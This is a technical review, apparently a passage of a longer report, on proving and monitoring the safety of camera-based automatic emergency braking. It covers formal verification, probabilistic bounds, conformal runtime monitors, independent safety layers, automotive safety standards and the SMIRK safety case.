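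The range of images in the proof is also very narrow. The published design draws the generator's four extra numbers from a standard normal distribution, but the proof restricts each to between −0.01 and 0.01. A single random draw falls in that range about 0.8 percent of the time, and all four do so about four times in a billion. For any given distance, the proof therefore covers something close to a single image. Cai and colleagues say faster methods are needed to handle wider ranges, sharper images and more state variables.

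### The undecided cells and CLIPPER

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, September 2026) re-examines the 3,868 cells that were still undecided for the 20 Hz convolutional controller. Its tool, CLIPPER, uses branch and bound. It calculates limits on what the car can do, and if these are too loose to prove safety, it splits the problem in two and calculates tighter limits for each half. It can split the range of distances or speeds at any point in the run, not just at the start, and follow the links between control periods without rounding to a grid each time.

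The tool is fast on problems without a camera. It took half a second to verify an adaptive cruise controller that receives exact distances and speeds, while the next fastest tool took 10 seconds. On the braking system, Akinwande and colleagues used 120 GPU-hours and settled 1,116 of the undecided cells, leaving 2,752 undecided.

Almost all of this progress came from calculating how far the car would roll if it never braked, which does not require analyzing the network. In the braking model, the deceleration is 0.009u + 0.0042, in scaled units, where the controller's output u lies between 0 and 1. A car that never brakes still slows at about a third of the maximum rate (0.0042/0.0132), which is far more drag than a real car has. Akinwande and colleagues found that such a car would stop in time from 1,105 of the undecided cells, and analyzing the network settled only 11 more.

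This casts doubt on what the earlier 20 Hz result showed. The number of simulated crashes is consistent with a maximum deceleration of roughly 7 to 8 m/s². Drag equal to a third of that would stop the car without any braking from 36 to 39 percent of all cells. The proved region covered 27 percent of the grid before CLIPPER and covers 38 percent now, so it may consist almost entirely of states in which the camera does not matter. The proved regions for the 10 Hz and 5 Hz controllers cover 57 and 60 percent of the grid, which is too much for drag alone to explain, so those proofs must depend on the network's braking.

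Akinwande and colleagues expect that the remaining cells will require splitting on the network's internal values. CLIPPER can do this, but its rule for choosing splits never selected such a split on any system they tested.

### A lower bound on the chance of stopping safely

The proofs so far must hold for the worst image in the set, so they fail for a detector that occasionally misses an obstacle. Cleaveland and colleagues instead calculated a lower limit on the probability that the car stops safely. Their method requires only a record of how often the detector found the obstacle at each distance, not a model of images.

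They first divided the distances into bins and counted the detections in each. The observed rate is only an estimate of the true one, so they replaced it with a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. Suppose the detector finds the obstacle in all n frames in a bin. If its true detection probability is p, this happens with probability pⁿ. A 95 percent interval leaves 2.5 percent on each side, so the lower limit is the value of p at which pⁿ = 0.025. For 100 detections in 100 frames,

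p = 0.025^(1/100) ≈ 0.964

A perfect record over 100 frames is therefore compatible with a detector that misses more than one frame in 30.

The overall result is reliable only if the intervals for all the bins are correct. With 20 bins, each interval is allowed an error probability of only 0.05/20 = 0.0025, or 0.00125 on each side. The lower limit for a perfect record then falls to 0.00125^(1/100), or 93.5 percent.

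These intervals describe the average over a bin, but detection is usually better at the near end than at the far end. Cleaveland and colleagues fitted a smooth S-shaped curve, a logistic regression, to all the data and measured how much it rose or fell within each bin. They then widened the interval by that amount on both sides. In their first test, they used an artificial detector whose true detection probability at distance x was

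p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(0.1(x − 35)))

Between 30 and 40 m this falls from 62 to 38 percent, so the interval for a 10 m bin must be widened by 24 percentage points in each direction. The interval for a bin from 32.5 to 37.5 m needs only 12. Narrower bins need less widening but contain fewer frames, which makes the confidence intervals longer.

The last step combines the intervals with a model of the controller and the car. Let P(s) be the lowest possible probability of stopping safely from state s. If the obstacle's detection leads to state s₁ and a miss leads to s₀, then

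P(s) = min over p of [p P(s₁) + (1 − p) P(s₀)]

where p can take any value in the interval for that distance. If the interval runs from 80 to 95 percent, and the chances of stopping safely are 0.9 after a detection and 0.6 after a miss, the minimum is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84. Software called PRISM starts from the states in which the car has stopped or crashed and works back to the starting state. It also assumes the worst wherever the rounding of distances and speeds leaves the next state uncertain.

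In the CARLA simulator, Cleaveland and colleagues recorded 181,000 images while approaching a red Toyota Prius at a constant 6 m/s. They compared the calculated limits with the 500 braking runs described earlier, 330 of which ended in a crash. Those runs put the true probability of a safe stop between 30 and 38 percent. The calculated range contained this whole interval for every bin width tried. An earlier method that used the observed detection rates without confidence intervals never gave a range containing the true value. Without the widening, their own method worked only for narrow bins.

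The confidence intervals are therefore worth the loss of precision, but the system they correctly described in this test was unsafe. A carmaker would need a lower limit close to 100 percent, and wide bins gave very loose limits.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions that favour the system. One is that, within each bin, the fitted curve changes at least as much as the true detection probability. Cleaveland and colleagues state this assumption and say that it largely held in their tests.

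Another assumption is that the frames are independent. The 181,000 images came from only 500 runs, about 360 from each, with the car moving roughly 0.6 m between frames. A 5 m bin would contain some 4,300 frames. If the detector found the car in all of them, the lower limit for 42 such bins would be 99.8 percent. But if the frames within a run always agree, the bin contains only 500 independent observations, and the limit is 98.5 percent.

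The calculation also assumes that the chance of a miss depends only on the present state, not on earlier frames. Suppose one detector misses 10 percent of frames at random, while another detects nine cars in ten in every frame and never detects the tenth. Both have a detection rate of 90 percent in every bin, so the method would give them the same lower limit. But the first misses five frames in a row once in 100,000 times, while the second does so for one car in ten. This problem hardly arose in the simulator, where the obstacle was always the same red Prius, but it could be serious in traffic, where errors cluster in this way.

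The method of Cai and colleagues is stronger on this point. Their proof holds for any sequence of values of the generator's extra numbers, including one that stays constant throughout the approach, so it covers persistent errors within its narrow range of pictures.

### Images outside the guarantee

The generator-based proof and the probabilistic limit both apply to a set of images fixed in advance. In Cai and Koutsoukos's simulation, the car hit the vehicle ahead when the rain rose above the range used in training. A proof for a generator that never produces heavy rain would not rule out that crash. Neither would a lower limit calculated from dry-weather data, because rain can push the detection rate below the bottom of every interval. In the earlier notation, the probabilistic limit applies to P, the distribution that supplied the data, but the car encounters images from Q.

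Adding rain to the generator's training images would extend the proof to simulated rain, but the gap between simulated and real images would remain. An attacker's patch also creates images that an ordinary generator would not produce. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with their generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. In principle, a limit on the network's response to small changes, like the one Wang and colleagues calculated, could extend the proof to real images if every real image were within a small distance of a generated one, but nobody can check this for images that no camera has yet recorded.

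None of these results limits how often an emergency system brakes falsely. Cai and colleagues, like Cleaveland and colleagues, required only that the car not hit the obstacle or come too close to it, so a system that braked hard on an empty road would pass. Wang and colleagues' limits on minimum speed and maximum distance do rule out needless stopping, but those limits work because the car is following another at low speed.

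One way to handle a changed environment is to measure whether the guarantee still applies. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) build a model with probability intervals from data in one environment and calculate an upper limit β on the chance of failure. They then collect data in the new environment and use Bayesian statistics to estimate the probability, 1 − γ, that its true behaviour falls within the model's intervals. They can then state with confidence 1 − γ that the system is safe in the new environment with probability at least 1 − β.

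As an example of how this could work for braking, suppose the model allows any detection probability above 93.5 percent in one bin, and all detection probabilities are considered equally likely before testing. If the detector finds the obstacle in 50 of 50 frames in the new environment, the probability that the true value is in the allowed range is 97 percent. If it finds the obstacle in only 45 of 50 frames, that probability drops to 11 percent, and the old guarantee probably no longer applies. With 20 independent bins, even if the detector finds the obstacle in all 50 frames in every bin, the probability that every bin is in range is only about 52 percent, so a useful answer would need far more than 50 frames per bin.

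Peper and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated vehicle following waypoints and on a standard control problem in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill. They report that it reliably distinguished familiar from changed environments. They did not test it on emergency braking. The check takes place before deployment and needs data from the new environment, so it is better suited to planned changes, such as selling a car in another country, than to sudden ones, such as fog.

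In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) instead change what the controller does while driving. They train a second network to output the set of true states that could have produced each perception output, under weather and light conditions listed by experts. The controller then acts on the most dangerous state in the set. For example, if the camera system reports 30 m and the true distance could be anything from 22 to 33 m, the controller would act as if it were 22 m.

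In simulated cruise control with different weather and roads, this correction prevented the safety violation in 33 of 45 scenarios that had been unsafe without it. The corrected scenarios took only 2.8 percent longer to complete on average, so the correction did not work simply by making the car drive very slowly. The designers could prove that the corrected system was safe if the set always contained the true state and the controller were safe with perfect perception. But the set comes from a trained network, and Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to sets that did not fully cover the true states. The correction therefore depends on the second network working in the conditions that mislead the first, and on experts having listed those conditions beforehand.

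## Detecting unfamiliar inputs while the car is driving

Experts cannot list every condition that a car will meet, so engineers also try to detect unfamiliar images as they arrive. A runtime monitor checks, during driving, whether the perception output is trustworthy. One common kind compares each camera image with the training images and raises an alarm if the difference is too large. It can do this without recognising snow or spray as such, and without the true distance, which is not available on the road. Cai and Koutsoukos built such a monitor for their simulated braking system, whose distance estimates failed in heavy rain.

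### Scoring how strange an image is

The monitor first gives each image a nonconformity score, which is higher when the image is less like the training images. The score could be the average distance to the most similar training images, but the car would then have to store the whole training set and search it for every frame. Cai and Koutsoukos instead tried two types of network that produce the score, training them on the same 8,160 images as the distance network.

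One detector is a variational autoencoder. Its first half compresses the image into 1,024 numbers, and its second half rebuilds the image from them. The compression is partly random, so the same image gives a slightly different copy each time. The score is the sum of the squared pixel differences between the original and the copy. A network trained only on dry or lightly rainy scenes should rebuild images of heavy rain badly.

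The other is a one-class network, which learns to map every training image close to a fixed point c. If φ(x) is the network's output for image x, the score is ‖φ(x) − c‖², the squared distance from that point.

A score has no meaning until there is something to compare it with. Cai and Koutsoukos therefore collected another 2,040 images in the training conditions, called the calibration set, and scored them in advance. The p-value of a new image is the share of calibration images that are at least as strange:

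p = (number of calibration scores ≥ the new score) / 2,040

If 51 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, p = 51/2,040 = 0.025. If 1,020 do, p = 0.5 and the image is ordinary.

When the new image comes from the same conditions as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its p-value is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and falls below 0.01 about 1 percent of the time. Methods that use rankings this way are called conformal, and they need no assumption about how the scores are distributed.

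### From small p-values to an alarm

One small p-value is weak evidence, because familiar images also produce them. The monitor therefore combines N p-values into a single number. The autoencoder version uses N copies of the current image, and the one-class version uses the last N frames. The combined number is called a martingale:

M = ∫₀¹ (εp₁^(ε−1)) × (εp₂^(ε−1)) × … × (εp_N^(ε−1)) dε

The formula works like a gambler's repeated bets that the images are unfamiliar. With ε = 0.5, each p-value multiplies the gambler's money by 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and one of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. If p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average factor is 1, so the gambler can expect to gain only if small values are too common. The integral averages over all values of ε, so there is no need to choose one.

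Ten p-values of 0.5 give M ≈ 0.2, while ten of 0.025 give M ≈ 221,000, whose natural logarithm is 12.3. The one-class version raises an alarm when the logarithm of M passes a threshold. For windows of ten frames, Cai and Koutsoukos tried thresholds of 12 and 14, so the p-values of 0.025 would raise an alarm only at the threshold of 12.

The autoencoder version also keeps a running total:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_{t−1} − δ)

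The detector raises an alarm when S passes a threshold τ. With δ = 6 and τ = 156, if log M stays at 20, S grows by 14 per frame and triggers an alarm after 12 frames. A brief anomaly adds too little to S to trigger one. In one run with only light rain, the p-values fell as the car approached a speed-limit sign that the autoencoder could not reconstruct accurately, and recovered after the car passed it.

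### The test in simulated rain

Cai and Koutsoukos tested the monitors on the 200 runs described earlier, 108 with familiar rain and 92 in which the rain became heavier than in training. Each row of the table covers two threshold settings.

| Monitor | False alarms, of 108 runs | Missed shifts, of 92 runs | Average delay, frames | Typical time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, 5 copies | 0–2 | 0 | 17.9–19.8 | 18.7 ms |
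| Autoencoder, 10 copies | 0 | 0 | 18.7–19.3 | 37.4 ms |
| Autoencoder, 20 copies | 0–2 | 0 | 17.6–18.5 | 75.2 ms |
| One-class, 5 frames | 1–2 | 0 | 15.1–20.9 | 2.2 ms |
| One-class, 10 frames | 0–1 | 0 | 14.4–17.8 | 2.2 ms |
| One-class, 20 frames | 0–1 | 0 | 12.0–13.3 | 2.2 ms |

The delay starts when the rain leaves the training range. In one setting with ten copies, it was 18.65 frames, or 0.93 s at 20 frames a second. A car moving at 26.9 m/s covers 25 m in that time.

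That delay may be acceptable for a car that is already braking gently. Suppose the car starts 97.56 m away, slows at 3.8 m/s², as in the successful run described earlier, and the rain leaves the training range after 2 s. When the alarm comes, the car is 35 m from the obstacle and moving at 15.8 m/s, and it can stop in 15.5 m by braking at 8 m/s². This is a calculation, because the runs ended at the alarm. For an emergency stop begun at the last useful moment, the delay increases the stopping distance from 45 m to 70 m.

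On real roads, rain often starts well before an obstacle appears, and in those cases the delay in detecting the rain does no harm. A ladder sticking out of a van is harder to detect in time because it comes into view only during the approach. The rain test did not include a case like this.

The autoencoder with 20 copies takes about 75 ms per image, but a new image arrives every 50 ms, so a real car would have to skip frames. Cai and Koutsoukos nevertheless describe all the versions as fast enough. They ran their timing tests on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, where the distance network needed only 3.9 ms.

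The monitor missed no shifts in 92 runs, but by the same kind of confidence interval that Cleaveland and colleagues used, it could still miss almost 4 percent of such shifts. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the thresholds by searching for settings with an average delay below 25 frames, apparently on the same runs, so the detection record may be better than it would be on new runs.

### The limits of the guarantee

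Conformal methods limit false alarms with a mathematical guarantee. If the new images and the calibration images are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, then p-values fall below ε in at most about a fraction ε of cases. The guarantee does not cover detection, and a monitor that gave every image a random score would satisfy it while detecting nothing. Detection depends on the scoring network, and an autoencoder may reconstruct some unfamiliar images well enough that the monitor misses them.

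Even a low false-alarm rate per image can produce too many false alarms per hour. At 20 frames a second, the camera records 72,000 images an hour, so a rate of 0.1 percent would produce 72 false alarms an hour. Combining p-values is meant to reduce this number, but the simulated test was too short to show that it does so enough. If each of the 108 familiar runs lasted 7 s, they total less than 13 minutes of driving, and having no false alarms in that time is compatible with a true rate of about 17 an hour.

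Successive video frames are also far from independent. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge this, and assume that frames within a short window differ mainly by random noise. Their results give some reason to doubt that assumption, because the version with 20 frames and a threshold of 16 raised one false alarm in the roughly 15,000 windows from familiar runs. If the p-values were independent and evenly spread, the chance of log M passing 16 in any one window would be at most e⁻¹⁶, or one in 9 million, and the chance of even one false alarm across all those windows would be below 0.2 percent.

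The autoencoder version has a similar problem because all N copies come from a single image. If that image is hard to rebuild, all N p-values will be small together, and making more copies mostly repeats the same evidence.

A better approach is to treat a whole stretch of driving as one observation. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) splits real driving data from Waymo, a robotaxi company, into 8.8 s scenarios, with 1,066 for calibration and 567 for testing, so frames from one scenario never appear in both sets. But the guarantee still assumes that new scenarios resemble the calibration ones, and the paper notes that a shift in region or weather would require more robust methods. A monitor's false-alarm rate is therefore well-founded only in conditions similar to those in its calibration data.

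### Unfamiliar images and wrong estimates

A braking system needs to detect when its distance estimate is wrong, and an unfamiliar image is only an indirect sign of that. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate the difference with a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes. It was right on 93.7 percent of the original pictures and 80.4 percent of brightened copies. Suppose a monitor sees 100 of each and flags all the brightened pictures and none of the originals. It rejects about 80 correct answers, catches about 20 errors, and misses the roughly 6 errors on the originals. Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should score monitors by how many wrong predictions the monitors catch.

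The same problem appeared when Cai and Koutsoukos tested their monitor on a different driving network, using black lines painted on the road to steer the car off course. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining monitors that check for different problems. One checks that the system is inside its operational design domain, another checks for images unlike the training data, and a third checks for signs that the network is failing. The paper applies this approach to runway detection for landing aircraft, but the division also suits cars well. A rain sensor could have detected the shift that Cai and Koutsoukos studied without any neural network, although it would not detect the ladder.

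A monitor can check a network's internal values for signs of failure. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if these values lack the features the network normally uses, even when the image looks ordinary and the output confidence is high. For a network that estimates distance using the point where a car touches the road, the monitor might check whether the internal values represent that point.

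Other monitors examine the output. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes one that finds missed objects by comparing the two views of a stereo camera and following objects from frame to frame. These comparisons could also catch errors in distance estimates. A car approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s gets 1 m closer every 50 ms, so a 5 m jump in the estimated distance over that time must be an error. An estimate that is 10 percent too long throughout the approach would pass this check but could still make the car brake too late.

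Large pretrained models may make better monitors because they are trained on many more kinds of scene. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, report that one such model detected, with over 90 percent accuracy, unfamiliar images that closely resembled familiar ones. However, it needed the names of the unfamiliar classes, so someone had to anticipate them. Hodge and colleagues also recommend monitoring for slow changes across many images. On a car, this might reveal lens wear even when no single frame looks strange.

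### Sharing a small computer with the braking network

A monitor takes computing time from the network it protects. In *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, Yuhas and Easwaran (2023) designed a monitor and an object detector together for a Jetson Nano, a small computer with 2 GB of memory. The system braked if the object detector called for it or if the autoencoder-based monitor signaled heavy rain. If a network missed its deadline, the system discarded its result and did nothing.

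They measured a design by its risk per image:

R = 3 × P(missed braking) + 1 × P(false braking)

Missed braking received a higher weight than false braking because it can cause a head-on collision, while false braking can cause a rear-end one. An automated search then varied the image sizes, monitor type and alarm thresholds.

| Design | Images per second | Detector's image, pixels | Monitor's image, pixels | Risk |
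|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 4 | 192 × 192 | – | 0.634 |
| Detector and monitor | 4 | 160 × 160 | 64 × 64 | 0.210 |
| Detector and monitor | 3 | 384 × 384 | 16 × 16 | 0.274 |

The best design gave the detector a slightly smaller image to leave time for the monitor. It cut the modelled risk from 0.6337 with the detector alone to 0.2104, a fall of 67 percent. Yuhas and Easwaran report the reduction as 42.3 percent, which is the difference between the two scores. A monitor that compared rebuilt images with the originals, as Cai and Koutsoukos's autoencoder does, always did worse because it missed too many deadlines. No design worked at 5 images a second, and at 4 a second a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 5 m between decisions.

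The system is still not usable, even with the lower risk. Most of the remaining risk of 0.210 came from false braking, so the system braked falsely on between 10 and 21 percent of images. It would probably have done worse under a realistic definition of danger, because the study counted braking as correct whenever a vehicle or pedestrian was visible, however far away. Heavy rain also made up four-fifths of the dataset, so the results reflect unusually rainy conditions. Yuhas and Easwaran acknowledge that the risk calculation wrongly assumes successive images are independent, and that the result holds only if the test data matches real use.

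What the study does show is that adding a monitor can make a system slower, and that engineers should judge the two networks together.

### What the car should do after an alarm

Hodge and colleagues mention calling on a human operator or switching to a safe mode with reduced performance. Rahman and colleagues add a third option, which is to hand control to a simpler system that is less capable but safe. All three are harder in a car whose driver expects emergency braking to work unaided.

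A warning is the mildest response, but it can come too late. At 26.9 m/s, the car travels 25 m during a monitor delay of 0.93 s and 54 m during a driver's reaction time of 2 s, then needs 45 m to stop. The total of 124 m is more than the distance of about 100 m at which Cai and Koutsoukos's runs began. A warning about steady rain could come much earlier, but it would add little to what drivers can already see. Drivers would also learn to ignore the warning if it were often false.

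Disabling automatic braking prevents false braking caused by unfamiliar images, but it also removes protection when the driver's own view may be at its worst. A driver who missed the message would still be relying on automatic braking. An attacker could also exploit this response. The painted lines triggered the monitor even in the 36 runs where they did not cause a crash, so a pattern that did not cause a perception error might still disable automatic braking.

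If the car has radar, it can ignore the camera and brake on the radar signal alone. An independent sensor worked well in the OpenPilot simulation described earlier, but many designs use the camera to rule out harmless radar echoes, such as those from a steel plate in the road. Without the camera, the car must either brake for more harmless echoes or ignore more real obstacles.

Braking on every alarm is hard to justify, even with Yuhas and Easwaran's weights, which penalize a missed collision three times as heavily as needless braking. If q is the probability that a collision is imminent when the alarm sounds, the expected penalty is 3q for not braking and 1 − q for braking, so braking is better only if q is above one in four. On an ordinary road, q will be far below that for almost all images that are merely unfamiliar.

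Slowing down gently is safer for the traffic behind, and going from 20 to 15 m/s cuts the braking distance at 8 m/s² from 25 to 14 m. Rahman and colleagues describe a robot that switched to cautious behaviour whenever an autoencoder flagged its camera image as unfamiliar. The robot had fewer collisions than the system it was compared with and finished sooner. This response suits automated vehicles, which control their own speed. In a car with only emergency braking, the driver sets the speed and may press the accelerator again.

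### Independent safety layers

Another approach adds a second, simpler system that monitors the road with its own software, and often its own sensor, and brakes if the car is about to hit something. One version is the Simplex architecture. The second system does not evaluate the network and is easier to verify, so the car's safety no longer depends on proving anything about the network.

The design that Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, extend uses a lidar detector based on geometry. The detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle x metres away if the obstacle's height y satisfies

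y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the software. Suppose k = 0.01 and b = 0.1 m. The detector then finds anything 0.6 m high within 50 m. With a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 8 m/s², a car can stop in that distance from 24.6 m/s, which becomes its highest safe speed. Lower obstacles require a lower speed.

The older design brakes to a full stop for any obstacle that the main system has missed, including some in an adjacent lane. Bansal and colleagues let the safety layer use the lane markings that the main network detects. The safety layer then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores the rest.

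Tests in the CARLA simulator replayed driving commands recorded on an empty road, so that the main system behaved as if it had not seen the obstacle. Each combination was run ten times.

| System | Obstacle in lane: runs with a crash | Obstacle in lane: routes finished | Obstacle in next lane: routes finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| With the older safety layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
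| With the new safety layer | 0 | 0 | 7 |

No car crashed when the obstacle was in the next lane, so every stop the older layer made there was false braking. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car stopped safely and the run ended. In a separate simulator, the safety layer could send the obstacle's position to the main planner, and the car finished 29 of 39 routes by changing lanes in time.

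The safety guarantee assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are stationary, though it also holds for vehicles moving away. It does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road. All the runs took place in clear daylight without other traffic.

Sharing the lane markings also makes the safety layer less independent. Suppose lane and obstacle detection both fail, the lane error alone causes an accident 10 percent of the time, and the missed obstacle would cause one 90 percent of the time without a safety layer. If the lane error misleads the new safety layer half the time, the formulas Bansal and colleagues derive give an accident probability of 50.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for the older layer and 91 percent with no safety layer.

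Bansal and colleagues exclude this double failure from the guarantee and call lane detection independent of obstacle detection because neither function uses the other's output. But both outputs come from the same network and the same sensor data. Snow that hides the lane markings could also hide an obstacle from the network, so the two failures may well occur together when the safety layer matters most.

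*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* describes a safety layer with its own low-mounted lidar, its own small computer and direct control of the brakes. It monitors only the area the car's body will sweep through on its planned path. The shape of this area matters on bends. In simulations at up to 30 km/h, with a post at the outer edge of the car's path, the layer always detected the post when it used a parallelogram-shaped area, but too late to prevent a collision in 36.1 percent of runs. When it used a strip traced by the car's two rear corners, it missed the post in 57.7 percent of runs. When it used an area that followed all four corners, it detected the post every time and the car never hit it.

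The rule for when to brake had more mixed results. When a car ahead braked, the system gave a brake command in all but 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions. The exceptions were slow approaches to a stopped car. But with crossing traffic, it missed about a quarter of the avoidable collisions.

Even that figure overstates performance, because a brake command counts as a success whether or not the car stops in time. For crossing targets, the command came on average only 0.35 s before the impact would have occurred. The simulated brakes took 0.2 s to respond and then decelerated at up to 7.5 m/s², so a car braking 0.35 s before impact could stop in time only from about 8 km/h or less. Slowing down can still help if it gives a pedestrian time to get clear.

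This layer also depends on the system it checks, because it gets the planned path from the main computer. If the car follows a different path from the one the main computer sends, the lidar will check the wrong part of the road.

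## Safety standards and the written safety case

A carmaker that has tested a braking network, proved limits on its errors and added a monitor still has to show that the whole system is safe enough to sell. Engineers present the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Several standards set out what the argument has to cover, but they do not specify how much evidence is enough, so the people who write a safety case choose many of the numbers in it. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) note in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* that each company has to decide how to collect its evidence and how to argue that it is sufficient.

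### Faults, weaknesses and AI errors

*Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* limits the scope of ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), to hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction, for example because a camera cable breaks. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can control it. Together, these ratings determine how strict the development process has to be.

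The ratings depend on judgement. Borg and colleagues rated false braking as almost uncontrollable because the driver has no chance to counteract it. Pavlitska and colleagues judged that a driver can possibly recover from wrong manoeuvres caused by false obstacles, although they considered more automated cars, whose drivers would if anything be less ready to react.

In the rain crash that Cai and Koutsoukos simulated, the camera recorded the scene correctly and the network ran as designed, but the estimated distance was wrong. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards like this, which arise without a malfunction. It defines its goal as the absence of unreasonable risk from inadequate specification or performance, and its scope expressly includes emergency intervention systems.

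Developers who follow ISO 21448 list the risks, look for conditions, such as fog or low sun, that could trigger each one, and change the design if the system responds unacceptably. They then test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until they judge the remaining risk small enough. The standard excludes cybersecurity, so adversarial patches fall under ISO/SAE 21434.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adds guidance on inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI components. It also describes properties of AI systems that can support a safety argument. The document focuses on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

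UL 4600, an American standard, provides criteria for judging a safety case but does not prescribe its form, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains that the standard covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. An ordinary car with AEB is outside its scope because a driver is in charge, but the standard's approach can still guide the safety argument for such a car.

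| Standard | Subject | Current edition | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults | 2018 | Third edition in working draft |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault | First, June 2022 | Study of a working draft began in July 2026 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI components | First, December 2024 | New ISO 8800 series registered in October 2026 |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for unsupervised products | Third, March 2023 | – |

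All three ISO documents are therefore changing. ISO marked the AI specification for revision in February 2026, little more than a year after publishing it. A series of full standards will replace it, beginning with ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and *Part 2*, on general requirements. Work on a companion report, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began in June 2026. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast that the new ISO 26262 would appear in 2027, with updates for AI. For now, carmakers have a general framework for their neural networks but few agreed ways to measure their safety.

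### From a hazard to a number

Borg and colleagues published a complete safety case for SMIRK, an open-source system that brakes for pedestrians in a driving simulator. They stress that nobody should use it in a real vehicle. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components, which has six stages:

| Stage | What the engineers do |
|---|---|
| 1. Scope | State which of the system's safety requirements the component has to meet, and in what setting |
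| 2. Requirements | Turn these into specific requirements for the component |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data for development, internal testing and verification |
| 4. Learning | Train the model and test it on the internal test data |
| 5. Verification | Test it on data that had no influence on its training |
| 6. Deployment | Install it in the whole system and test that in the intended setting |

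Engineers can return to earlier stages as problems appear. Stages 2 to 6 each end with a written argument, and the process produces 34 items of evidence, including documents, datasets and the model.

Like the radar-guided design described earlier, SMIRK uses radar to measure distance and the camera only to confirm what the object is. When the time to collision with an object falls below 4 s, a detection network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector, an autoencoder like the one in Cai and Koutsoukos's monitor, then compares the part of the image containing the detection with the training data. Finally, a set of rules rejects implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

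The project's hazard workshop identified the dangers of missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. Borg and colleagues covered both with one system requirement, that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. To meet it, the component has to identify pedestrians whenever the radar gives a time to collision under 4 s. It also has to reject false detections that do not resemble the training data.

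Neither statement is precise enough to test, so they added numerical limits. The component has to identify pedestrians within 80 m with 93 percent accuracy and miss no more than 7 percent of those within 50 m. Its false positive rate within 80 m may not exceed 0.1 percent per image. In 99 percent of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. The 80 m range fits the 4 s threshold, since a car at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h covers 78 m in that time.

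The 93 percent figure comes from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance. Borg and colleagues checked that it suited SMIRK, but they did not derive it from an acceptable collision rate. The figure also does not distinguish scattered misses from persistent ones. The five-image limit helps to rule out persistent misses. It is also stricter, because a detector that missed 7 percent of images at random would meet the 93 percent figure but still miss two or more images in 4.2 percent of five-image sequences.

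### Data and tests of the network

The simulator has only eight human figures. Borg and colleagues recorded each one in 616 scenarios, crossing the road or walking along it at various speeds, angles and distances. They also recorded five geometric shapes, such as cones and spheres, in 20 scenarios each, to represent objects that the car should not brake for. They used three of the human figures for development, two others for internal testing and the remaining three for verification. The verification figures were a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers who had taken no part in developing the network ran the verification.

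The table gives the results for the network alone and with the anomaly detector.

| Requirement | Internal test: alone | Internal test: with detector | Verification: alone | Verification: with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 93% identified within 80 m | 96.0% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| At most 7% missed within 50 m | 0.28% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false positives per image within 80 m | 0.42% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
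| At most 1% of five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.21% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The network alone failed the false-positive requirement on both datasets, and the anomaly detector corrected this. But on the verification data, the detector also raised the number of missed pedestrians within 80 m from 210 to 2,972.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement. However, their results table uses a 3 percent limit for the five-image sequences, while the written requirement allows only 1 percent. The version with the anomaly detector reached 2.3 percent, so it failed the written requirement. The network alone passed that requirement but failed on false positives. Neither version met all the requirements as written, because reducing false braking increased missed braking.

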